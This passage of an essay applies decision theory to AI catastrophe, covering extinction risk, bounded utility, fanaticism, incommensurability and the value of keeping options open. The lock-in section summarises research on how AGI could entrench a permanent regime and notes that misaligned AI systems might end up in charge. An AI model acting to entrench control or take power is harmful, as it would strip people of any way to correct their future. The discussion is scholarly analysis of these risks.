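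An evaluator could also average the theories' valuations, weighting each by their confidence in it. Greaves and Ord show in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* that as the number of lives grows, this method increasingly favours the options that rank highest on the total and critical-level views, even if the evaluator thinks those views are probably false. With 90% confidence in the person-affecting view and 10% in the total view, extinction is as bad as 1.5 trillion early deaths, and the person-affecting view contributes only 7 billion of them. But this result assumes that an early death is equally bad on both views, which neither view requires. A different common unit could give a very different average.

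### Astronomical waste

*Astronomical Waste*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), is the best-known use of the total view in this area. It estimates how many lives humanity loses by delaying the settlement of space. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay would prevent more than ten trillion lives. If computers powered by the stars could simulate human minds, the figure would be about 10²⁹ lives per second.

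Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than developing technology quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes only a tiny fraction of the future, while extinction wastes all of it. Since 1% of a billion years is 10 million years, Bostrom calculates that lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. In the running example, a delay lowered the combined chance of extinction and lock-in from 15% to 10%, which by this calculation would justify waiting more than 50 million years.

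Speed matters more on a person-affecting view, because people alive today might benefit from radical life extension if it arrives before they die. Bostrom says that someone with this view has to balance the risk of extinction against the risk that people die of old age while they wait. He modelled this trade-off in detail in 2026.

Critics who accept neutrality reject the argument because it counts the absence of new people as a loss. Others doubt that the future will be good. Bostrom considers it a modest assumption that future lives would be worth living, but Mogensen cites writers who think human extinction might be desirable because of the suffering people cause to animals. Other reasons to prevent extinction don't depend on the number of future people. Some philosophers, for example, value humanity as something that already exists and is worth conserving.

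Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, accepts the total view for the sake of argument but disputes the numbers. In 2013 Bostrom supposed that a billion people could live on Earth at a time for another billion years, for a total of 10¹⁶ lives. Lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation. Thorstad replies that this reduction must apply to the risk over the whole billion years, so humanity would need at least a one-in-100-million chance of surviving that long. That would require keeping the risk of extinction below about two in a million per century for ten million centuries, most of them beyond our control.

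Future risks also make survival today less valuable, because humanity may go extinct later anyway. The table uses Thorstad's estimates for a population of ten billion per century. Its last column applies them to the total view in the invented example.

| Risk of extinction per century | Expected future lives | How bad extinction now is, in early deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 billion | 68 billion |
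| 1% | 1 trillion | 1.5 trillion |
| 0.1% | 10 trillion | 15 trillion |

If the risk of extinction is 20% per century, extinction is only 8.5 times as bad on the total view as on the person-affecting view. Oddly, the more dangerous an evaluator thinks the coming centuries are, the less value they see in preventing extinction in this one.

Thorstad's third objection is that populations don't grow just because there is room for them. Birth rates have fallen below replacement in most developed countries. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which the world settles at 1.66 births per woman and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. On the total view, if 30 billion more people would otherwise be born, extinction now would be as bad as 53 billion early deaths.

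These corrections are large, but they depend on current trends continuing. Thorstad's demographic estimates leave out digital minds, which advanced AI might make possible and whose numbers wouldn't depend on human birth rates. The table also assumes the same risk in every century. Some longtermists think that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period, after which the risk will fall to a very low level and stay there. If an evaluator gives that a 1% chance, and ten billion people per century could then live on Earth for 500 million years, this possibility adds 500 trillion expected future lives. On the total view, the badness of extinction would then depend almost entirely on that 1% chance.

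## Deciding whether utility has limits

On the total view, a long, safe future could dominate the evaluation of extinction even at a probability far below 1%, if it had enough people. A future with a probability of one in 100 trillion would count for as much as one with a probability of 1% if it had a trillion times as many people.

An evaluator can prevent this by using bounded utility, which stays within finite limits however good or bad the outcome. The standard gamble doesn't settle whether utility should be bounded, because any finite list of outcomes has a best and a worst. Savage's axioms imply that utility is bounded, but an evaluator who finds that hard to believe could reject one of the axioms instead.

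### A gamble that beats all its prizes

The argument from Savage's axioms used a prospect with infinite expected utility. The best-known example is the St Petersburg gamble. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The outcome has a utility of 2 if this takes one toss, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three, and so on. If utility has no upper limit, there are always outcomes at least this good, such as versions of F in which the flourishing lasts longer and longer. Each possible result adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite.

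*Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs, 2020) derives the same problem without relying on an infinite total. If the game stops after n tosses, and gives nothing if the coin hasn't landed heads by then, it is worth exactly n. The full game gives at least as much in every case and more in some, so it is worth more than n, for every n. It is therefore better than any outcome with a finite utility, including every prize it can give, so whoever plays it is certain to end up with something worse than the gamble itself.

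This breaks the principle that if prospect A is better than every possible outcome of prospect B, then A is better than B. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) call this prospect-outcome dominance in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. Here A and B can be the same gamble, so the principle would imply that the gamble is better than itself.

Continuity fails too. S is better than extinction and worse than the gamble, so continuity requires that some chance of the gamble, with extinction otherwise, be as good as S. But if extinction has utility 0, any chance p above zero of the gamble is worth more than p × n for every n, and is therefore better than S.

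The sure-thing principle holds for finitely many cases but not for infinitely many. Russell and Isaacs show how this can lose someone money, using the example of Lin, who values money in proportion to its amount. Lin owns a ticket for a St Petersburg game that pays in dollars. A stranger offers to swap it for a ticket to a separate, identical game and add $100, so Lin pays $50 for a ride to the stranger's house. When she arrives, she learns that the stranger's coin landed heads on the fourth toss, which makes that ticket worth $16. Her own ticket is still worth more to her than $116, or any other sum, so she refuses the swap and goes home $50 poorer. She would have refused whatever the stranger's ticket had turned out to be worth. In another version, she foresees that news about her own ticket will lead her into a bad trade, and pays $50 not to hear it.

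Russell and Isaacs point out that if Lin is excused because each choice was reasonable when it was made and nobody has to answer for the combination, the victims of ordinary money pumps are excused too. Anyone who relies on money-pump arguments to defend independence should therefore be worried by Lin's case.

A limit on utility removes the problem. If no prize can be worth more than 1,024, the first ten possible results each contribute 1 and all later results together contribute 1, so the gamble is worth 11. This is more than the prizes of 2, 4 and 8, and less than the others.

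### The dismal theorem

Utility can also lack a lower limit. With a curvature of 2, the utility of consumption is u(c) = 5.5 − 1/c. This function has an upper limit of 5.5, which matters a good deal in Jones's models of AI, but no lower limit, because 1/c grows without bound as consumption approaches zero.

The table shows an invented risk to future consumption. Consumption has a two-thirds chance of staying as it is today. The pattern in the table continues forever, with each further halving of consumption a quarter as likely as the one before.

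| Consumption (today = 1) | Probability | Utility lost | Value of an extra unit (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 | 4 |
| 1/4 | 1/16 | 3 | 16 |
| 1/8 | 1/64 | 7 | 64 |

The expected loss of utility is finite, at two-thirds. But to find out how much people should sacrifice now for guaranteed consumption later, we multiply the probabilities by the last column. Every row adds 1, so the total is infinite. There is therefore no limit to how much people should sacrifice per unit for the first tiny amount of guaranteed consumption.

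Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that real risks can have this shape. If economists knew that the growth of consumption followed a bell curve of known width, extreme losses would be so improbable that the total would be finite. But they have to estimate the width from limited data, and averaging over all the possible widths gives a curve with "fat tails", on which extreme results are much more likely. More data make the tails thinner, but never thin enough to make the total finite, because disasters seldom appear in the data. The probability that consumption halves repeatedly falls only as a power of the number of halvings, while the value of an extra unit of consumption quadruples with each halving, so the total is infinite. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem.

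Weitzman knew that a government could not use an infinite price, so he set a minimum level of consumption, below which people die. He derived it from something like the value of a statistical life for a whole civilisation. If that value is 100 times annual consumption per person, the minimum is about 1% of today's consumption. If it is 1,000 times, the minimum is about 0.1%. The price is then finite, but an extra unit of consumption is worth 10,000 times as much at the first minimum as it is today, and a million times as much at the second. Weitzman argued that the infinity is easy to remove, but that the price still depends on a number nobody knows.

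The economist William Nordhaus replied in 2009 that the dismal theorem holds only under limited conditions. The theorem needs utility to fall without limit as consumption approaches zero, which Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, finds unrealistic. It would imply that we should spend $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid even if the probability of a collision were 10 to the power of minus one million. The theorem also needs a very fat tail. Nordhaus examined falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and found that severe falls were common but the tail was too thin. Something like the theorem would follow only if the curvature of utility were at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe.

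The asteroid is a good objection to utility without a floor. The data on output are less convincing for AI, because every country in them survived, and past wars and depressions are weak evidence of how likely something worse than all of them is. Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, had also pointed out that Nordhaus used the same kind of utility function in his own climate models. If that function gives absurd results in extreme cases, those models' recommendations also depend on the choice of formula.

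The formula for consumption assigns death a utility of 0, so survivors close to starvation, rather than extinction, account for the infinite losses. An evaluator who decides that nothing is worse than death, as Weitzman in effect did, still has to say how bad it would be for everyone to die.

### A finite species on a finite planet

Broome thinks Weitzman was clearly wrong to put no limit on how bad a catastrophe could be: "We are a finite species living on a finite planet." Broome's argument rules out infinite losses, but the limit may be so high that very small probabilities can still matter a great deal. If Earth could support 10¹⁶ more lives, as Bostrom supposed, a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction would be an expected loss of 10,000 lives on the total view.

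Broome's reply also concerns only Earth. Settling the Virgo Supercluster would raise the limit enormously without removing it, so the reply would still hold as long as we could be sure that there is some maximum. But even if every possible future is finite, there may be no largest one. In the St Petersburg gamble, for example, each prize is finite, but there is always a bigger one.

Wilkinson, in *The unexpected value of the future*, argues that if we count all lives equally, wherever and whenever they occur, and add up their value, the expected value of the future may not even be infinite. It may be undefined. A coin-tossing game called the Pasadena game shows how this can happen. Its prizes alternate between gains and losses: 2, −2, 8/3, −4 and so on, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. The expected value should be

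1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …,

which comes to about 0.69 if we add the terms in this order. If we take two gains for every loss, the same terms come to about 1.04, and other orders give any total we like. Nothing about the game makes one order correct.

Nobody will ever offer us the Pasadena game, but Wilkinson describes a future whose expected value is also undefined. Civilisation spreads to places so far apart that the accelerating expansion of the universe prevents a disaster in one from reaching the others. Each settlement has some chance per year of dying out, and at least as great a chance of founding another. If the two chances are equal, the settlements are certain to die out eventually, yet the expected number in any future year stays at one, because a few possible histories contain a great many. Added up over endless years, these expected numbers give an infinite total. If life in the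 settlements might be good or bad on average, the expected value is positive infinity plus negative infinity, which is undefined.

In the running example, F could supply the positive infinity and L the negative infinity. Forgoing the system wouldn't help, because S might lead to the same settlements later. No two options would be comparable, even when choosing between two breakfast cereals or deciding whether to save a child's life, which are among Wilkinson's examples.

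One might object that growth can't continue forever, or that some disasters could strike everywhere at once. Wilkinson replies that we don't know either of these things, and that any probability above zero for the model makes the whole calculation undefined. This is the weak point of the argument, because it requires us to assign a positive probability to an entire pattern of chances that extends to ever larger numbers. That is a bigger commitment than admitting that any particular number of people might live. Wilkinson accepts that we might reasonably refuse to make it for the Pasadena game, but considers the refusal less plausible for the model of settlements.

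Bounded utility would solve the problem of prospects with no expected utility, because an average of numbers between two fixed limits always exists. Wilkinson prefers to keep adding up value without a limit, and proposes a stronger version of expected value theory that can still compare such prospects.

### The devil's tickets

Limits on utility have drawbacks, as Beckstead and Thomas show with a story about someone on their deathbed who receives a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to trade it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by 0.1% of its current level. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is almost certainly worthless.

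| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Probability of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | about 0.5 |
| 6,904 | 10⁶⁹⁰⁴ | about 0.001 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 10⁻²¹ |

Each trade looks like an improvement, yet the last ticket looks far worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of the value of prospects must have at least one of three unattractive features:

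- **A reckless theory** ranks a tiny chance of some enormous but finite gain above any sure thing. This holds however good the sure thing is and however small the chance.
- **A timid theory** sometimes refuses to accept a slightly lower probability of a prize, however much bigger the prize becomes.
- **A non-transitive theory** allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

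If a theory isn't timid, the devil can always find a prize big enough to make the next trade an improvement, and enough small reductions will bring the probability of winning as low as he likes. If the theory is also transitive, it must rank the last ticket above the first, which makes it reckless.

Expected utility theory is reckless if utility has no upper limit and timid if it has one. Buchak's risk weighting doesn't change this. With r(p) = p², a one-in-a-trillion chance has a weight of only 1 in 10²⁴, but if utility has no upper limit, a big enough prize still outweighs any sure thing.

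Suppose the utility of y happy years is y/(y + 100), which never reaches 1. Someone with this utility function accepts the first five trades but refuses the sixth, keeping a 99.5% chance of 100,000 years rather than taking a 99.4% chance of a million. This seems sensible, and a defender of bounded utility could reasonably end their argument there.

Beckstead and Thomas illustrate the point with a rescue plan that has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. The plan is then changed so that, if it works, it has a 99% chance of saving 10,000 lives and a 1% chance of saving 999. This is surely better, since a successful rescue will probably save ten times as many people and at worst saves one fewer. A second change raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. After 1,000 such changes, the plan has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves nobody. A theory that is timid about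 saving lives has to reject at least one change in a sequence like this, even though no single change risks more than one life.

Lower limits on utility are even harder to accept. If y years of misery have a utility of −y/(y + 100), then 1,000 years for certain has a utility of −0.909, while a 90% chance of a billion years and a 10% chance of none has an expected utility of −0.900, so the gamble ranks higher. An evaluator who sets a lower limit may likewise gamble with tyranny, because once a regime is near the limit, its utility can hardly fall any further.

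Limiting utility also doesn't stop an evaluator from favoring actions that help only in very unlikely cases. Imagine a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out a conspiracy theory that its happy past was a fraud. If the past really was happy, utility is already close to its limit, and helping everyone alive would add almost nothing. It could then be better to help a few people if the conspiracy theory is true than to help everyone if it is false, because there is much room for improvement only if the theory is true.

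### Lives in distant galaxies

In that utopia, the value of helping people now depends on what happened long ago. Beckstead and Thomas argue that timid theories generally have this fault, and the fault leads to an argument for recklessness, which Russell (2021) calls "fanaticism" in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*. The table shows how many happy lives result from two options here, X and Y, and from events we can't affect in a distant galaxy.

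| | 99.9% chance | 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Option X, here | 9,000 | 0 |
| Option Y, here | 0 | 1,000 |
| Distant galaxy | 1,000 | 0 |
| Option X and the galaxy | 10,000 | 0 |
| Option Y and the galaxy | 1,000 | 1,000 |

X is obviously better than Y if creating happy lives is good at all. The distant galaxy is the same either way, so by the principle Russell calls separability, it shouldn't change the ranking. But in the last two rows, the choice is between a 99.9% chance of 10,000 lives and 1,000 lives for certain, which is one of the devil's trades. If we should always accept such trades, fanaticism follows.

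Russell finds that separability, in its general form, can't be true if only the number of happy lives matters. In his example, a St Petersburg lottery, P, creates 2, 4, 8 or more lives. Two other lotteries, Q and R, have the same chances but create one life fewer in each case (1, 3, 7 and so on). P is better than either Q or R. Separability then implies that two copies of P, one here and one far away, are better than Q here and R far away.

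An extra coin flip can link the lotteries. If it lands heads, Q creates one life and R creates one fewer than twice as many as P. If it lands tails, Q and R swap results. Q and R each still have the probabilities they are supposed to have, and together they always create as many lives as two copies of P. For example, if P creates 8 lives, one of Q and R creates 1 and the other creates 15, for a total of 16. The two copies of P would therefore have to be better than a pair of lotteries that always creates the same total number of lives.

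Russell also finds that an argument Wilkinson gives for fanaticism relies on a general principle that is inconsistent with fanaticism. The arguments can still work with restricted versions of both principles. For example, separability causes no contradiction in the table above, which has only two possible results, so an evaluator could accept it for cases like that and reject it for infinite lotteries. Russell doesn't know whether fanaticism is true and calls all the consistent views "very strange".

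### Ignoring tiny probabilities

A more direct way to avoid recklessness is to ignore any outcome whose probability is below some threshold. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a 1714 letter, and several philosophers have recently defended versions of it.

The simplest version ignores any outcome whose probability is below some threshold, so its results depend on how finely we describe the outcomes. A 50% chance of ten happy years is well above any plausible threshold, but those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each extremely improbable. If we list these separately, we have to ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas therefore consider a better version, which ignores the best and worst outcomes of each prospect, up to some small total probability, except to break ties.

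Ignoring probabilities below a threshold still gives odd results near the threshold. A chance just below it of creating 10⁸⁰ happy lives is treated as no better than a chance just above it of creating one. Recklessness also remains possible above the threshold. If the threshold is 0.00001 and utility has no upper limit, a 0.000011 chance of some large enough prize is better than any given sure thing.

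For AI, a more practical objection is that small risks add up. Suppose the threshold is one in a million and 1,000 training runs each carry a one in two million risk of extinction. A developer who considers each run separately ignores the risk every time, but together the runs have about a one in 2,000 chance of killing everyone. The developer could assess the runs as a group, but then whether the risk counts depends on which runs are included, and the rule doesn't specify that.

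Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks*, prefers not to set an exact threshold. On this view, decision theory is a useful model that stops working somewhere among very small probabilities and very large values, and we can then ignore its results without being irrational. The philosopher Richard Chappell objected in the comments that any complete set of choices about the devil's tickets will still be reckless, timid or non-transitive, however informally someone arrives at it. Schwitzgebel answered that it is reasonable not to commit oneself in advance. That may be fine for a person who will never face such a choice, but an evaluator whose ranking of AI policies depends on one has to give some answer or leave those policies unranked.

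### Making extinction infinitely bad

Some people would instead say that extinction is infinitely worse than any ordinary loss. Representing this view takes a pair of numbers rather than a single one. The evaluator first compares the options' probabilities of extinction, and looks at ordinary utility only if those are exactly equal. This kind of utility is called lexical because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter and then by the second. It violates continuity, since no chance of a better outcome, however high, can make up for any chance of extinction. Russell (2020), in *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, shows that ordered lists of bounded numbers can represent preferences without continuity even when a prospect has infinitely many outcomes.

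Two real options almost never have exactly the same probability of extinction, so the second number would hardly ever matter, and poverty, disease and war would hardly ever affect the evaluation. Suppose that S carries a one-in-a-trillion risk of extinction and that the regime in L could reduce this to zero. A lexical evaluator would have to prefer permanent tyranny. They could declare lock-in infinitely bad as well, but they would then need to know how to weigh lock-in against extinction, which brings back the trade-offs they were trying to avoid.

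Even under this rule, going ahead could be the better choice. If an advanced AI system reduced the risk of extinction from pandemics and asteroids by slightly more than the extinction risk it added, the developer would have to build it, whatever it did to people's lives.

Evaluators whose utility has no upper limit can end up in a similar position without meaning to. If any chance of a long enough finite life is better than a given sure thing, the same chance of an infinite life must be better too. Beckstead and Thomas call the result "infinity obsession". Someone with it prefers any chance of an infinite good, however small, to any guaranteed finite good, unless they are sure the infinite good is impossible.

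### When the probabilities are percentages

In a speech that mentioned advanced AI, the Australian minister Andrew Leigh said that low-probability events of enormous scale make economists uncomfortable (Australian Treasury, 2026). But many published estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are between 1% and 20%, and even a 1% chance of death is worth taking seriously. Jones compares the risk with Covid-19, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) also concludes that even a low probability of an AI catastrophe would justify substantial spending.

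A single project might reduce the risk of extinction only slightly, say from 10% to 9.9999%. Most of the proposals above count such a reduction in full, even though the change in probability is tiny. With bounded utility, it is worth one-millionth of the difference between survival and extinction. A rule that ignores the most extreme 0.1% of a prospect still counts a 10% chance of extinction, so it gives the reduction almost exactly the same value. The project saves 8,000 lives in expectation, counting only people alive today.

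Limits on utility make more difference to the value of success. Suppose that F would lead to 10¹⁶ future lives and S, the result of forgoing the system, to 10¹³. Going ahead has an 85% chance of F and a 15% chance of extinction. If utility is proportional to the number of lives, S has a thousandth of the utility of F, and the developer should go ahead unless the chance of extinction is above 99.9%. If the utility of N lives is instead N/(N + 10¹²), the utility of F is almost 1 and that of S is 0.909. Going ahead then has an expected utility of about 0.85, which is less than that of S, so the developer should forgo the system. The limit on utility changes the decision even though the example involves no tiny probabilities.

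An evaluator can find out whether rare outcomes matter by adapting a test that Nordhaus describes for building codes. Planners who ignore any earthquake with a chance of less than 1% a year might ban building within 100 metres of a fault. They can repeat the analysis with cut-offs of 0.1%, 0.01% and so on. The rarest earthquakes don't matter if the distance soon levels off, but if it keeps growing, to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, there is no best policy.

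In the running example, going ahead scores 0.0375 higher than forgoing. We could add a one-in-a-billion chance that the system leads to a civilisation across the galaxy with a utility of a trillion. If utility has no ceiling, this adds 1,000 to the score for going ahead, and the chances of extinction and lock-in no longer matter. A ceiling of 2 would reduce the addition to two billionths.

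## Valuing a future that cannot be revised

Setting a lower bound on utility doesn't determine how far above it L belongs. So far L has had a utility of −0.25, based on an invented judgement about a gamble, but perhaps no single number fits.

### How a regime could become permanent

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) defines lock-in by how predictable the future becomes. A feature of the long-run future is locked in at a given moment if it was notably uncertain before then and far fewer possibilities remain likely afterwards. Extinction counts, and so does the point after which no powerful actor is likely to adopt values outside some narrow range. Toby Ord had earlier defined lock-in as key aspects of a civilisation's future becoming almost impossible to change. That definition leaves out a dictator who could reform the regime but never will, even though the future is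 just as firmly fixed. Finnveden and colleagues admit that their own definition doesn't distinguish a rash decision from the settled view of a society that has thought hard and would still listen to arguments. L counts as lock-in under either definition.

Past regimes have all been fragile. The Nazis' "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after 12 years when it lost a war, and other governments changed course when their leaders died or when new technology favoured new values. Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, could remove these causes of change. A regime could store its goals in an AI system, keep copies in many places and use error correction to stop them degrading. AI systems could replace the officials and soldiers who might otherwise drift from the regime's goals or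 rebel. When a new question came up, it could ask a fresh copy of the original system, or poll many copies and follow the majority. If the regime already dominated the world, it could watch everyone else closely enough to stop rivals from arming.

The three researchers are especially confident that such a regime could last for millions of years on Earth, since it could halt economic growth and technological progress. The weakest step in their argument is getting AI systems to adopt and keep the intended goals. Nobody yet knows how to do this reliably, and the researchers say they can't rule out every source of drift. If this step fails, they expect misaligned AI systems to end up in charge, which could be another form of lock-in.

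A regime doesn't need all this technology at the start. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes a world government that is secure for ten years, uses that time to secure another twenty, and then uses those to secure forty more. The paper calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Lock-in could also happen without a world government. If star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever settles them first could keep them indefinitely.

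Greaves points out that even a totalitarian takeover that seemed very likely to last might turn out to be brief. Suppose an evaluator assumes that one in five takeovers that look permanent collapses quickly and the world returns to S, which has a utility of 0.8. A takeover then has an expected utility of 0.8 × u(L) + 0.2 × 0.8, where u(L) is the utility of true lock-in. With a 5% chance of takeover, going ahead beats forgoing as long as u(L) is above −1.45. Without any chance of recovery, the threshold is −1.

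### When neither future is better

Suppose an evaluator compares extinction with a fully described version of L and judges that neither is better. If the two were equally good, then slightly improving L, by giving everyone one extra day of holiday a year under the same regime, would make it better than extinction. But it is hard to believe that an extra day of holiday could determine whether humanity should die out. If it can't, then extinction is neither better than L, worse than L, nor equally good, and the completeness axiom fails.

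This is the small-improvement argument. Andersson and Herlitz (2022), in *Value Incommensurability*, trace the modern form of the test to the philosopher Joseph Raz, who called options that behave this way incommensurable. Their example is a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's who had to choose between joining the Free French in England and staying with his mother. One could object that such options have a ranking we just don't know. Andersson and Herlitz reply that asking friends or experts wouldn't help the student find one. The objection is stronger for L because we know so little about the regime. Some of the difficulty may disappear once someone describes it.

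Broome explains this differently in *Incommensurateness is vagueness*, a chapter of the same book, where he compares "better than" with "redder than". Some colours are definitely redder than a given reddish orange, some are definitely not, and some in between are borderline. On one standard theory, a vague term has many precise versions, called sharpenings, and a vague statement is definitely true only if it is true on all of them. Extinction may be better than L on some sharpenings of "better" and worse on others. The extra holiday changes the verdict on only a few sharpenings, so neither outcome becomes definitely better than the other.

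The rival view is that it is definitely false that either extinction or L is better than the other, and definitely false that they are equally good. Broome once argued against this view with what he called the collapsing principle. Suppose it is definitely false that Y is better than X, but not definitely false that X is better than Y. X is then ahead in the comparison, so under the principle X is definitely better.

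Luke Elson found a counterexample to the principle. He prefers to holiday in large countries, and size makes no other difference to him. China is definitely large, Ireland definitely isn't, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, while France might be better than Ireland, so by the principle France is definitely better, which can be true only if France is definitely large. But comparing France with China in the same way implies that France is definitely not large. Broome accepts that the principle isn't always true, though he considers the example contrived and still thinks vagueness is the better explanation. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* disputes that vagueness rules out true incommensurability, and offers a formal model that allows both.

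### Utility functions that must all agree

An evaluator can represent either kind of gap with a set of utility functions instead of one. One prospect is better than another if it has the higher expected utility on every function in the set. If the functions rank two prospects differently, the evaluator leaves the pair unranked. The Stanford entry *Decision Theory* supports this approach by noting that many theorists, following Jeffrey, let a rational person have incomplete preferences as long as they could be completed without breaking the other axioms. Each function in the set represents one way to complete them.

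Suppose the evaluator is sure about the utilities of F, X and S but can only place the utility of L between −9 and −0.25. The table includes the earlier delay option, which has a 90% chance of F, 6% of X and 4% of L.

| Option | u(L) = −0.25 | u(L) = −1 | u(L) = −9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 0.8375 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Delay | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| Forgo | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Going ahead is better than forgoing only if L is above −1, so the evaluator can't rank these two options. Raising S from 0.80 to 0.81 wouldn't change this, as the small-improvement test predicts. But delay is better than going ahead in every column, because it has a higher chance of F and a lower chance of each disaster. The evaluator can therefore rule out going ahead immediately without deciding how bad lock-in is. Delay and forgoing remain unranked unless the evaluator can establish whether L is above or below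 −2.5.

As with a range of probabilities, the evaluator needs a rule for choosing between unranked options, and a rule that allows either one can lead to a bad sequence of choices. In Broome's version of Sartre's example, a student turns down a fairly safe journey to England and stays with his mother. The next day only a more dangerous journey is available, and he takes it. He never chooses the worse of two options, but the journey he takes is definitely worse than the one he refused.

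A government could do the same with AI. It might reject a ban that comes with a valuable trade deal, worth 0.82, and continue towards release, then a year later accept a ban without the deal, worth 0.80. Release is unranked against both bans, but every function in the set ranks the ban the government rejected above the one it accepted. Broome used to say that someone in this position does nothing wrong. He now thinks vagueness offers a better solution, because an option in the borderline zone can be closer to or further from being better, while true incommensurability has no obvious degrees.

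### The cost of closing off options

Lock-in also removes the chance to learn. Suppose a world government is deciding on a permanent law about digital minds. There is a 0.6 probability that moral theory T1 is true, in which case their wellbeing matters as much as ours. Otherwise theory T2 is true, and it doesn't. Policy A gives digital minds full rights, which fits T1, and policy B treats them as software, which fits T2. Each policy is worth 1 if the theory it fits is true and 0.2 if it isn't. The government can also wait for one period before deciding, which subtracts 0.05 from the value of the outcome and has a 50% chance of revealing which theory is true.

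| Option | If T1 is true | If T2 is true | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock in A now | 1 | 0.2 | 0.68 |
| Lock in B now | 0.2 | 1 | 0.52 |
| Wait, then lock in the better policy | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.79 |

If the government waits and learns nothing, it chooses A, as it would today. Waiting helps only if T2 is true and the government finds out, because it can then switch from a policy worth 0.2 to one worth 1. The expected gain, which economists call an option value, is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.16. Subtracting the 0.05 lost by waiting leaves waiting worth 0.11 more than locking in A.

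The result depends on the government acting on what it learns. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that a dictator might discover what is morally valuable and not care, or might avoid finding out so as not to have a change of heart. If the government would switch to B less than about 31% of the time after learning that T2 is true, the option is worth less than the 0.05 given up for it.

Waiting is also less attractive if somebody else might act first. If there is more than a 13% chance that a rival will meanwhile impose a permanent regime worth 0, locking in A now is better. If the rival's regime would be worth −1, a 6% chance is enough. This is the usual argument for racing, and here it depends on the probability that a rival will impose such a regime, which the people in the race have reasons to exaggerate.

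The evaluator shouldn't subtract a further penalty for irreversibility. The utility of L already accounts for centuries in which nobody could correct the regime's mistakes, and the 0.79 already includes the benefit of being able to choose later. Counting either again would overstate the value of caution.

Some proposals aim to preserve such options. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that major treaties should expire unless governments renew them, and that nobody should be allowed to claim resources in space for now. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) recommends aiming for "viatopia", a state in which society can still guide itself towards a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. Keeping options open may require some lock-in, because a completely flexible society could vote for tyranny. Finnveden and colleagues think it could be good to make an institution stable against everything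 except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection.

### A society that approves of itself

Forethought thinks the subjects of a permanent tyranny after AGI would probably not secretly hate it, contrary to the usual picture, because rulers could design most new minds, and perhaps their biological children, to support the regime. Rulers wouldn't need to spy on citizens who were certain never to rebel. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) likewise defines permanent disempowerment as the loss of all meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and of any realistic way to regain it, which can happen while humans survive and prosper.

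If utility represents the preferences of the people living in an outcome, a regime like this could score above S. An evaluator could instead use the preferences of people alive today, but a medieval evaluator following the same rule would have condemned much of what we now consider progress. An evaluator who calls L bad even though its inhabitants love it needs a standard of value that doesn't depend on approval, and moral theories disagree about what that standard is.

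### Extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1

In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill measure futures on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future, defined as the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, is 1. "Extinction" means that humans die out and no morally valuable successor replaces them. They value other futures using standard gambles between these two. The scale therefore assumes completeness, so it can't represent an evaluator who finds extinction and lock-in incomparable.

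The running example also sets extinction at 0, but F, which it sets at 1, may be far worse than the best feasible future. Suppose F is worth only 0.1 on the new scale. S is then worth 0.08 and going ahead is worth 0.08375, so the ranking is unchanged. But turning one percentage point of the chance of F into a chance of the best feasible future would add 0.009, more than twice the 0.00375 advantage of going ahead over forgoing. Small differences in how a good future turns out could then matter more than the choice between going ahead and forgoing.

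Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that F could well be this low. They describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are free, peaceful and very happy, and then list ways it could still lose most of its potential value. Its people might treat digital minds as property, for example, or use only a tiny part of the resources they could reach. In one simple model, the value of the future is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but the expected product is only about 0.03, because a low value for any one factor makes the whole product low.

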